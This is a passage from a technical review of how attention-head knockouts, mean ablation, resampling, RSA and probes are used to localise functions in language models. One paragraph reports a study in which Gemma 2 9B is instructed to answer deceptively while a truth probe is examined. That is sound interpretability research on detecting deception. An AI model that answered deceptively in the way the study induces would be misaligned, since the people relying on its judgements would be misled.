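Both terms are drops in accuracy on the same task, which makes the subtraction fairer than a comparison between two different tasks. For most tasks, removing the circuit hurt accuracy more than removing an equal number of random components of the same types. But the average specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of estimating importance and 5.4 with another. Removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. The conclusions also held under mean ablation.

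So a group can beat its matched random controls and still belong to a set of components that every task needs. This evidence is less damaging for attention heads than for circuits in general, because most of the overlap consisted of feed-forward blocks. In the two Gemma 2 models, these blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits found by the first method. The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

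Knockouts of heads alone can look much more specific. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026), zeroing five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 points. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points.

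They found the heads without testing each one. Compressed sensing recovers a list of numbers from few measurements when most of the numbers are close to zero. Bair and colleagues switched off a random 2% of the heads, about 20, and scored the model on 100 problems. They repeated this 100 times with different heads and fitted

$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j| ,$$

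where $M$ is the number of runs, $y$ holds their scores, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if run $i$ removed head $j$, $\beta_0$ is the score with no heads removed, and $x_j$ is the estimated effect of removing head $j$. The last term pushes most of the $x_j$ to zero. The five most negative values mark the chosen heads. Removing heads one at a time would take 1,024 runs. In one comparison, that slower search found five heads worth 47.9 points, and compressed sensing found five worth 48.4.

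With these settings, each head is off in only about two of the 100 runs, so the estimate for each head is noisy. On average, a third of the five chosen heads were also in the top five from the one-at-a-time search. Most of the damage came from two heads, and the selection of the other three probably means little. The formula also assumes that the effects of heads add up, so it can miss heads that matter only in combination.

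The heads in this study look specific partly because of how they were selected. The method sometimes returned "universal" heads, whose removal damages many tasks, and Bair and colleagues filtered these out, so the remaining heads were bound to look fairly specific. Removing just one universal head, in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, lowers scores on the general benchmarks by 37.9 points. But the filter doesn't easily explain why the damage follows the skill across datasets. Removing the heads found on GSM8K lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic dataset by 60.2 points, and removing those found on the arithmetic dataset lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points. The evidence is weaker for swearing, another ability in the study, because the final test used 12 prompts and six of them had been used to choose the heads.

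### A lost function or an unfamiliar input

Even when the zero is applied in the right place, it may be a value that the head never produces in normal use. Later layers could then fail because they lack the head's information, or because they are receiving an unusual input. Huang names this as a limitation and did not test another replacement value.

An independent researcher reported on a forum that two ways of knocking out the same attention head changed a feature's activity in opposite directions. The experiment used Gemma 2 2B and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a residual vector as a sum of many "features", most of them inactive at any one time. The feature in question responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing a head in layer 12 lowered the feature's activity by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its mean raised it by 7%. The researcher had been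 about to describe the head as the driver of the feature before running the second test. This is one head in one model, and the effect sizes come from a single run.

Bair and colleagues found no such conflict for their mathematics heads. Zeroing the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. On the arithmetic dataset, the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points. The difference between the two methods on GSM8K is smaller than the standard deviations across repeated searches. On arithmetic, the difference is 4.8 points, and the standard deviations are 4.3 for zeroing and 9.4 for mean ablation.

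Zeroing a head also removes the constant part of its output, which mean ablation leaves in place. This difference could explain the two outcomes. If the score changes roughly in proportion to what is removed, the gap between the two knockouts estimates the effect of losing the constant part. That effect is about 4 points of the 40.6-point drop on GSM8K, and more than the entire drop in the forum case.

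Zeroing and mean ablation should therefore agree for heads whose output depends heavily on the prompt. The two mathematics heads whose knockout caused most of the damage are like this, since earlier work found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The two methods are likely to disagree for heads that write almost the same vector every time. One universal head in layer 0 of Llama 3.1 8B attends overwhelmingly to the marker that opens the text. This marker is always the same token and nothing comes before it, so the head must write nearly the same vector on every prompt. Zeroing the head lowers scores on the general benchmarks by 13.2 points. Mean ablation should have almost no effect, but Bair and colleagues report it only for the mathematics heads.

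The result of mean ablation depends on the texts used to compute the mean, so it isn't necessarily right when the two methods disagree. In the forum case, the mean came from the test prompts, all of which contained a repeated word. If the head signals a repetition on all these prompts, the mean contains at least part of that signal, and mean ablation preserves it. The 7% rise therefore doesn't show that the head is unimportant. A mean computed from texts without repetitions would be a better test.

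*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses reference prompts that differ from the test prompts only in lacking the rule being studied. The test prompts contain worked sums that are all one too high, so a model that follows the pattern should answer 7 to "3+3=". The heads under test carry this "add one" rule. The paper averaged each head's output over 100 reference prompts, which have the same layout but use ordinary addition. Whether the heads' output was set to zero, replaced with this mean, or replaced with their output on a matching ordinary prompt, the model always gave the ordinary sum. A model thrown off by strange inputs would be unlikely to add perfectly, so the knockouts clearly removed a function in this experiment.

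### What resampling adds

A head's mean output can itself be a value that the head never produces. For example, if a head outputs 13 when a sentence's subject is plural and 7 when it is singular, and both are equally common, the mean is 10. Resampling instead uses the head's output on another prompt, chosen at random, so the replacement is always a value that the head produces.

| Replacement | New output on a plural prompt | Change on a plural prompt | Average squared change, all prompts |
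|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | −13 | 109 |
| mean | 10 | −3 | 9 |
| resampling | 13 or 7 | 0 or −6 | 18 |

For any distribution, resampling changes the output twice as much as mean ablation in squared terms, because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. Unlike the other two methods, resampling also gives the later layers false information, because half the time it replaces the heads' output for a plural subject with their output for a singular one. The loss then includes the harm from false information as well as from missing information.

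*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes mean ablation as the weaker test of whether a component is irrelevant. Setting a truly irrelevant component to any value it takes during pretraining should not affect the model's behaviour, and the mean is only one convenient value. The paper also notes that methods that swap activations between paired prompts miss anything the two prompts have in common. Resampling within a narrow set of prompts has the same weakness as the forum post's mean.

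An effect that appears only under resampling may come from the resampled activations rather than the chosen heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one band of prompts works better on that band than circuits from other bands do. It kept the circuit running and replaced the activations of everything else. With resampled replacements, the circuit had a small advantage in every model (p ≤ 0.028). With means, no model showed a significant advantage, and with zeros the advantage disappeared. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from specialisation. For models with 410 million parameters or more, the result with zeros adds little support, because accuracy was below 0.4%, too low for an advantage to show. The result with means is stronger evidence, although the larger models were still being compared with a baseline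 close to zero.

The choice of replacement can matter less than which heads are removed together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when other heads fail. It ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone. The chance that this ranking placed a backup head above a head that isn't a backup was 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with means, 0.69 with resampling, and 0.70 with random values of the same mean and spread, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper's own ranking, based on removing heads jointly, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with every replacement.

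Removing only part of the heads' output is a further check, but the results can be confusing. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), zeroing five to ten heads in Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, raised the score on 30 competition problems from 30.0% to 36.6%. Halving the same heads' outputs lowered it to 20.0%. These changes amount to only two more right answers and three fewer, so they may be noise. But halving also had a larger effect than zeroing on three of the four other benchmarks, in the same direction each time. If that pattern is real, losses don't grow in proportion to how much of the output is removed, and splitting a loss into constant and varying parts is only a rough guide.

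### Heads that score high on both lists

Two scores can choose different heads and still be related, so removing the top heads on one score may measure the effect of the property that the other score measures.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran into this problem with induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. When they took the top 2% of heads on each list, the two groups shared no heads in seven models and 5 to 15% in the others. The overlap was small only because the cut-off was strict. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector list. As the researchers knocked out more heads from each list, up to 20% of the model's heads, the two groups shared more and more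 heads.

Their first knockouts used the plain lists. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads lowered it even more. They then repeated the knockouts with exclusion. To remove $n$ induction heads, they went down the induction list and skipped every head in the top 2% for function vectors, and they did the reverse for function-vector heads. With exclusion, in models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. Earlier studies had apparently blamed induction heads for lost accuracy that came from removing heads high on both lists.

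Yin and Steinhardt otherwise selected the heads carefully, scoring the function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measuring accuracy on 19 others. They used mean ablation, and got similar results when they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with outputs from other heads.

"About as much as random" needs some care, however, because the random groups seem to have come from all heads. As in the comparison with novelty heads, a random group therefore includes some of the top function-vector heads (about two in a group of 100 from 1,024), while the induction group includes none. Knocking out induction heads may therefore do more harm than knocking out ordinary heads. Random groups that also exclude the top function-vector heads would settle this.

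With exclusion, which type of head mattered more also depended on the measure. Yin and Steinhardt measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as Olsson and colleagues had done when they linked induction heads to learning from context. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gain more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank in larger models. Accuracy on tasks with worked examples fell more when function-vector heads were removed.

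Excluding shared heads from a knockout can exaggerate a dissociation. Suppose ten heads serve both of two tasks, three serve only the first and three only the second. A knockout that skips the ten shared heads shows a perfect double dissociation, even though each task depends mainly on those ten. The risk is small when the lists hardly overlap, but it would be larger for concept heads and function-vector heads in Llama 3.1 8B, whose top-100 lists share 28 heads. One remedy comes from Li and Subramani's study of circuits, which divides each pair of circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, then removes each part separately. The 17-model sweep neither excluded shared heads nor divided the heads in this way.

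*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) applied exclusion to models with unusual training. It compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with a "grown" one, which began with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them, and a "looped" one, which runs the same block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads did more harm to tasks with worked examples, and removing induction heads did more harm to the gain from later context. When the researchers removed a larger share of the heads, removing induction heads harmed the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one.

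Growth copies heads, so some may be redundant. Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four layers. If these copies can still stand in for each other, removing a few would do little harm, which may be why the difference appeared only when larger groups were removed.

Kapl and colleagues compared the chosen heads with only three random sets of heads for the tasks with worked examples and 16 for the gain from context, so the smallest possible p-values are 0.25 and 0.06. The crossing also has a problem, because its two measures come from different knockouts. For the tasks with worked examples, they replaced the heads' outputs only at the last position of the prompt and at each later step of the answer, using averages from 29 other tasks. For the gain from context, they replaced the outputs at every position, using averages from ordinary text.

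The proof that a crossing rules out a single shared quantity assumes one knockout per group, which leaves one amount $r$ behind both measures. With two knockouts, function-vector heads ($F$) and induction heads ($I$) leave amounts $r_F$ and $r_I$ in the first test, and $r'_F$ and $r'_I$ in the second. The results then imply

$$r_F < r_I \qquad\text{and}\qquad r'_F > r'_I ,$$

which can both be true. The position of the knockout could easily produce this pattern. The function-vector score comes from restoring heads at the last position, so the first test removes those heads exactly where the score found them useful. An induction head that does its work earlier in the prompt loses nothing in that test. Running both measures with the same replacement at the same positions would remove the ambiguity.

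## Whether an unchanged measurement means an unchanged representation

Where an experimenter reads a representation can guarantee that it looks "spared", whatever the removed heads do. A transformer computes its layers in order, so on a fixed prompt the activity in layer 20 doesn't depend on any later layer. If the experimenter reads a concept from heads in layer 20, knocking out heads in layer 30 cannot change the reading. Knocking out other heads in layer 20 cannot change it either, because the heads in a layer run in parallel.

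If a study reads the concept from the same heads that the knockout removes, the representation will always look lost, even if hundreds of other heads still carry it, because the removed heads leave nothing to read.

One study could contain both mistakes. An experimenter might remove late answer heads while reading the concept from earlier concept heads, then remove those concept heads and read from them again. The design would then determine both concept readings, and only the other two of the four results in a double dissociation, the behavioural ones, would provide evidence about the model.

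To fix this, the removed heads must be in earlier layers than the readout heads, and the readout heads must come before the answer is produced. The readout heads must also stay in place during every knockout, so that all the scores come from the same heads.

### Removing the repetition heads

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* measured both accuracy and the representation after the same knockout in Llama 3.1 70B. It tested whether repetition heads, which attend to the repeated symbols in a pattern, build the concept that concept heads carry. There was some reason to think they do, because the repetition score correlated with the concept score across all the model's heads (ρ = 0.45) and the two kinds of head lie at similar depths.

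The researchers knocked out the 130 repetition heads described earlier, nine of which were also among the 150 strongest concept heads. The concept heads lie in layers 22 to 39. For the readout, the researchers used the 73 concept heads that lie in layer 34 or later and were not knocked out. The median layer of the removed heads is 28, so most of them come before the readout.

To calculate concept RSA in this experiment, the researchers measured how dissimilar each readout head's representations were for every pair of the 200 multiple-choice prompts, and did the same for 200 open-ended prompts. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of dissimilarities and averaged it over the readout heads. The correlation is high if a head represents the same patterns as similar in both formats. This is a different score from the one used to select the concept heads. The researchers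 also trained a classifier to identify the pattern from the combined outputs of all the readout heads.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Concept RSA | Pattern classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.5% | 0.401 | 100% |
| 130 repetition heads | 65.0% | 0.427 | 100% |
| 25 random heads, average of five groups | 66.7% | 0.384 | 100% |
| 130 novelty heads | 55.5% | 0.341 | 100% |

(The accuracy and RSA in the last two rows come from subtracting the reported changes from the intact values.)

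The random groups are the damage-matched ones described earlier. Knocking them out lowers log-probability more than knocking out the repetition heads does, but lowers accuracy less. The novelty heads, which attend to the odd symbol out, are only roughly matched by layer, because 103 of the 130 came from a nearby layer, up to five layers away.

The novelty control shows that RSA in these readout heads can fall. In both controls, RSA fell by roughly 0.004 for each point of accuracy lost. Knocking out the repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, which at that rate would lower RSA by about 0.02, but RSA rose by 0.026. This makes it hard to dismiss the result as mild damage that affected accuracy before RSA.

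Five random groups are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. Their RSA changes had a standard deviation of 0.016, which puts the repetition heads 2.7 standard deviations above the random average. The correction by Crawford and colleagues reduces this to 2.5, below the 5% threshold of 2.8 for five groups. The behavioural effect is also small, a loss of 11 of 200 questions, and knocking out one of the random groups led to a loss of 17.

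Here behaviour got worse but the measured representation did not, which is one half of a double dissociation. The other half would be a group of heads whose removal lowers RSA but not accuracy. The novelty heads are not such a group, because removing them lowered both.

The random groups satisfy the crossing condition only when behaviour is measured by accuracy. Accuracy is lower without the repetition heads, and RSA is lower without the random groups, but the difference in accuracy is only between three and four questions. On log-probability, removing the random groups did more harm, so the crossing disappears. Concept heads are the natural candidates for a group whose removal lowers RSA but not accuracy, but removing them also lowered accuracy in the 17-model sweep. The researchers claim only that the repetition heads are not essential for the measured representation.

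### How RSA can rise while the concept weakens

The rise from 0.401 to 0.427 doesn't have to mean that the concept became clearer. The similarity of two prompts depends on their patterns and also on other things, such as the words that fill the patterns. Write each similarity as $c + n$, where $c$ is the part due to the patterns and is the same in both formats. The rest, $n$, is unrelated from one format to the other and equally variable in each. The ordinary correlation between the formats is then

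$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_n^2},$$

and Spearman's version should behave in much the same way. If the patterns account for 40.1% of the variance, removing a tenth of the unrelated variance raises $\rho$ from 0.401 to 0.427. The repetition heads could plausibly supply such variance by passing on which word was repeated, though nobody has tested this.

More worryingly, the same formula means that the score can rise even when pattern variance is lost. If a knockout removes a quarter of the pattern variance and a third of the unrelated variance, $\rho$ rises to 0.43. The covariance between the two formats estimates $\sigma_c^2$ alone, so reporting it with the correlation would help show which part had changed. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) uses a version of RSA that compares squared distances and also concludes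 that irrelevant noise lowers the score.

Variation that both formats share has the opposite effect. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) warns that shared variation irrelevant to the task can confound RSA. In the repetition-head experiment, the number of different symbols in the eight patterns ranges from two (AAABAAAB) to five (ABCDEEDC). A head that only counted different symbols would represent prompts with similar counts similarly in both formats. It would get a positive score even though it could not tell ABABCDCD from ABBACDDC. Some of the 0.401 might therefore remain even if the head no longer represented the exact pattern.

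RSA also gives the most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what the model depends on most. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one simple and one complex. It got both right on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for around 5%. Under RSA, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the simple feature and very different from one trained only on the complex feature. A knockout could therefore destroy a feature like the complex one and hardly change the RSA result.

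In some models a single coordinate dominates the comparison. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured cosine similarities between random pairs of tokens in four older language models. When they removed the one coordinate out of 768 that contributed most to the similarities in the eleventh of BERT's 12 layers, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. They also zeroed coordinates one at a time and found that the ones that dominate cosine similarity do not dominate the models' predictions. A knockout that disturbs such a coordinate could change RSA a great deal without affecting the concept.

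Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising every coordinate before comparing vectors. They studied whole residual vectors, and a few coordinates may dominate less in the outputs of single heads, but standardising takes almost no extra work.

### A classifier that cannot register partial loss

The pattern classifier can miss changes that RSA detects, so its perfect score after every knockout is weaker evidence of an unchanged representation than it appears. Removing the novelty heads lowered the model's accuracy by 15 points and RSA by 0.060, so something had changed in the readout heads, but the classifier still identified the pattern on every prompt.

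The classifier received 9,344 numbers per prompt, 128 from each of 73 heads, and had to choose among only eight patterns. In cross-validation it was right on all the intact prompts, compared with 12.6% when the labels were shuffled. The researchers then froze it and applied it to the outputs after each knockout. It scores 100% as long as it ranks the right pattern first on every prompt, even by a narrow margin. Huang found the same ceiling when GPT-2 small got nearly every copying prompt right.

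The result rules out a complete loss of the pattern. Because the classifier was frozen, the result also shows that the pattern is still in a form that the classifier's original weights can detect. But it can't show whether half the signal has gone.

A saturated classifier also makes layers harder to compare. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that when a probe scores 100% in several layers, the "best" layer is whichever one the software picks from the tie. Any knockout in that layer then depends on the tie-break.

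The simplest remedies are to report the probability that the classifier gives to the right pattern, or to train it on fewer heads. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that keeps changing after accuracy has reached its limit. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way to do this is to train the classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next batch, so a classifier that learns quickly needs fewer bits.

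With eight equally common patterns, each label takes 3 bits to encode while the probe's predictions are no better than chance. If the probe predicts labels correctly with near certainty after 20 of 200 prompts, the labels take about 60 bits in total. If it needs 100 prompts, they take about 300. Both probes reach perfect accuracy, but the concept is much easier to read in the first case.

### The same knockout read at different layers

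Even a sensitive measure may give different results depending on how far downstream the experimenter takes it. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models separate the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how closely related the word's two uses were in each of 504 sentence pairs. Rivière and Trott measured the cosine distance between the word's two residual vectors at every layer and calculated how much of the variation in the ratings these distances explained ($R^2$). This is a representation measure because it depends only on internal activity.

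They looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. They disabled these heads by setting the matrices that compute their attention weights to zero. This is milder than a full knockout, because the heads still write to the residual stream, but their attention weights no longer depend on the content at each position. The controls were other heads from the same layers.

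In the 14-million-parameter model, which has 24 heads, the two chosen heads were in layer 3. The damage was greatest in that layer, where $R^2$ was 0.15 in the intact model. Disabling the chosen heads lowered it by about 0.03 more than disabling the control heads did. In the 410-million-parameter model, the researchers disabled six heads in layers 1 to 6. The effect was clearest in the first 12 of the 24 layers. By the last layers of the trained model, it was indistinguishable from the effect of the control heads.

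In the larger model, the representation looks spared at the last layer but may look impaired at layer 8. Later heads may have gathered the same information again. That would be self-repair of a representation, which McGrath and colleagues left open as a possibility. But the evidence is thin. Averaged over layers, knocking out the chosen heads lowered $R^2$ by only about 0.001 more than knocking out the controls, and the intact model's best $R^2$ was 0.52.

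The repetition-head experiment has the same ambiguity. Its readout begins in layer 34, six layers after the median repetition head, so other heads could have rebuilt the concept in between. The researchers left another 68 of the top 150 concept heads in place in layers 22 to 33, before the readout begins. Reading the concept layer by layer could show a dip followed by a recovery. Repetition heads in later layers can't affect a given reading, so each reading would have to account for them.

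### Wrong answers with the right concept inside

Even without a knockout, a concept can be readable in a model that answers wrongly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on the final layer, using only trials where the model had chosen a wrong candidate. In one test, the probe found the right candidate 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

The same is true in the repetition-head experiment. The classifier identified the pattern on all 200 intact multiple-choice prompts, but the model answered 59 of them wrongly, so its errors weren't due to the pattern being absent from its internal activity. Removing the repetition heads added 11 wrong answers.

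The question format is a likely cause. In a separate evaluation, the same model solved 90.0% of the open-ended questions in English and 68.5% of the multiple-choice ones. A knockout that only made the model worse at handling the list of options would lower multiple-choice accuracy without changing the pattern. That would be a real dissociation between the pattern and the answer format, but a less interesting one than a dissociation between a concept and its use. Measuring open-ended accuracy after the same knockout would test this.

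*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, lists reasons why a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. The probe may have picked up something correlated with the concept, as word frequency is with part of speech. Later layers may not use the information. A sufficiently flexible probe may also fit noise. Showing that a head is both readable and necessary is not enough either, since the heads in Quirke's transfer test were both and still failed to carry an instruction to another prompt.

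### When the representation goes and the answers stay

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, come close to showing the missing half of the dissociation, but with sparse-autoencoder features instead of heads. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as true or false, and used an existing linear probe for truth. They ranked the features in layer 20 by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's answer responds to each. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

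Removing 16 features that were high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number that were high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading more, by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones.

These results cross, but half of the crossing comes from the design. Tiwari and colleagues chose the probe-only features because they point along the probe's direction, then read the probe in the same layer where they had just removed them. The reading therefore changed by simple arithmetic, before any later part of the model could respond. Removing the probe-only features also flipped some answers, six times as many as removing random features did. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap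 narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

A lower probe reading may not mean that the model has lost any information. In Jiang's example, a model stores the same value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction gives $(0, y)$. The old probe then fails, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. Although $y$ is still present, the model's answers collapse if it uses the first copy, but not if it uses the second.

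Jiang tested small models trained to track either the depth of nested brackets or whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. When Jiang removed a probe's direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. In the bracket task, the removal lowered the models' task accuracy by close to a third, although the depth was still fully readable.

Evidence that a model does not use some information can mislead in the same way. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) decoded many task variables from a recurrent model that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Removing the probes' directions did about as little harm as random controls did. The model may not use those variables, or it may use them through directions that the removal left intact.

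Jiang's remedy is to remove a direction, train a new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. In two pretrained models, removing all these directions reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by under 3%. Most of the models' task performance therefore depended on representations that had looked unimportant. A similar check after a head knockout is to retrain the classifier on the readout heads. If the new classifier succeeds where the frozen one failed, the heads still represent the concept, but in a different form.

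If the concept really has gone and the answers are still right, the model may never have used the concept, or it may have switched to a backup route when the concept disappeared. The models in the experiment by Feucht and colleagues switched in this way when they went on copying English words after losing either kind of copying head.

Measurements on the intact model can't always separate an unused component from a dormant backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this by constructing a pair that look identical. A simpler example makes the same point. Let the score of the right answer be

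$$s = p + (1 - p)\,b ,$$

where $p$ is the main route, $b$ is a backup, and both equal 1 in the intact model. Removing $b$ alone leaves $s$ at 1, and a small change in $b$ has no effect either, exactly as for a component that does not appear in the formula. Only after $p$ has gone does removing $b$ lower $s$ from 1 to 0.

A search for backups can find none and still not rule them out. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models use to tell living from non-living things, then ran the same search on the remaining connections. The second search found almost nothing, which is good evidence against a second compact circuit. The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

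Finally, the task may be easy enough to solve without the concept. In five of the eight patterns used for the repetition heads, the right answer is the only symbol that appears once among the seven shown, such as B in AAABAAA. A model that always chose the symbol that appears once would answer these five patterns correctly, which make up 62.5% of the questions, without recognising any pattern. If it guessed among the four options on the rest, it would score about 72%, slightly above the intact model's 70.5%.

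So a knockout could completely erase the model's representation of the pattern without changing its accuracy. Removing 800 novelty heads has only a mild effect, which suggests that the model doesn't depend on them to find the odd symbol. But the function-vector heads attend to the odd symbol in the same five patterns, so the model could still use the shortcut. If it does so after a knockout, accuracy should stay about the same on these five patterns and drop on the other three.
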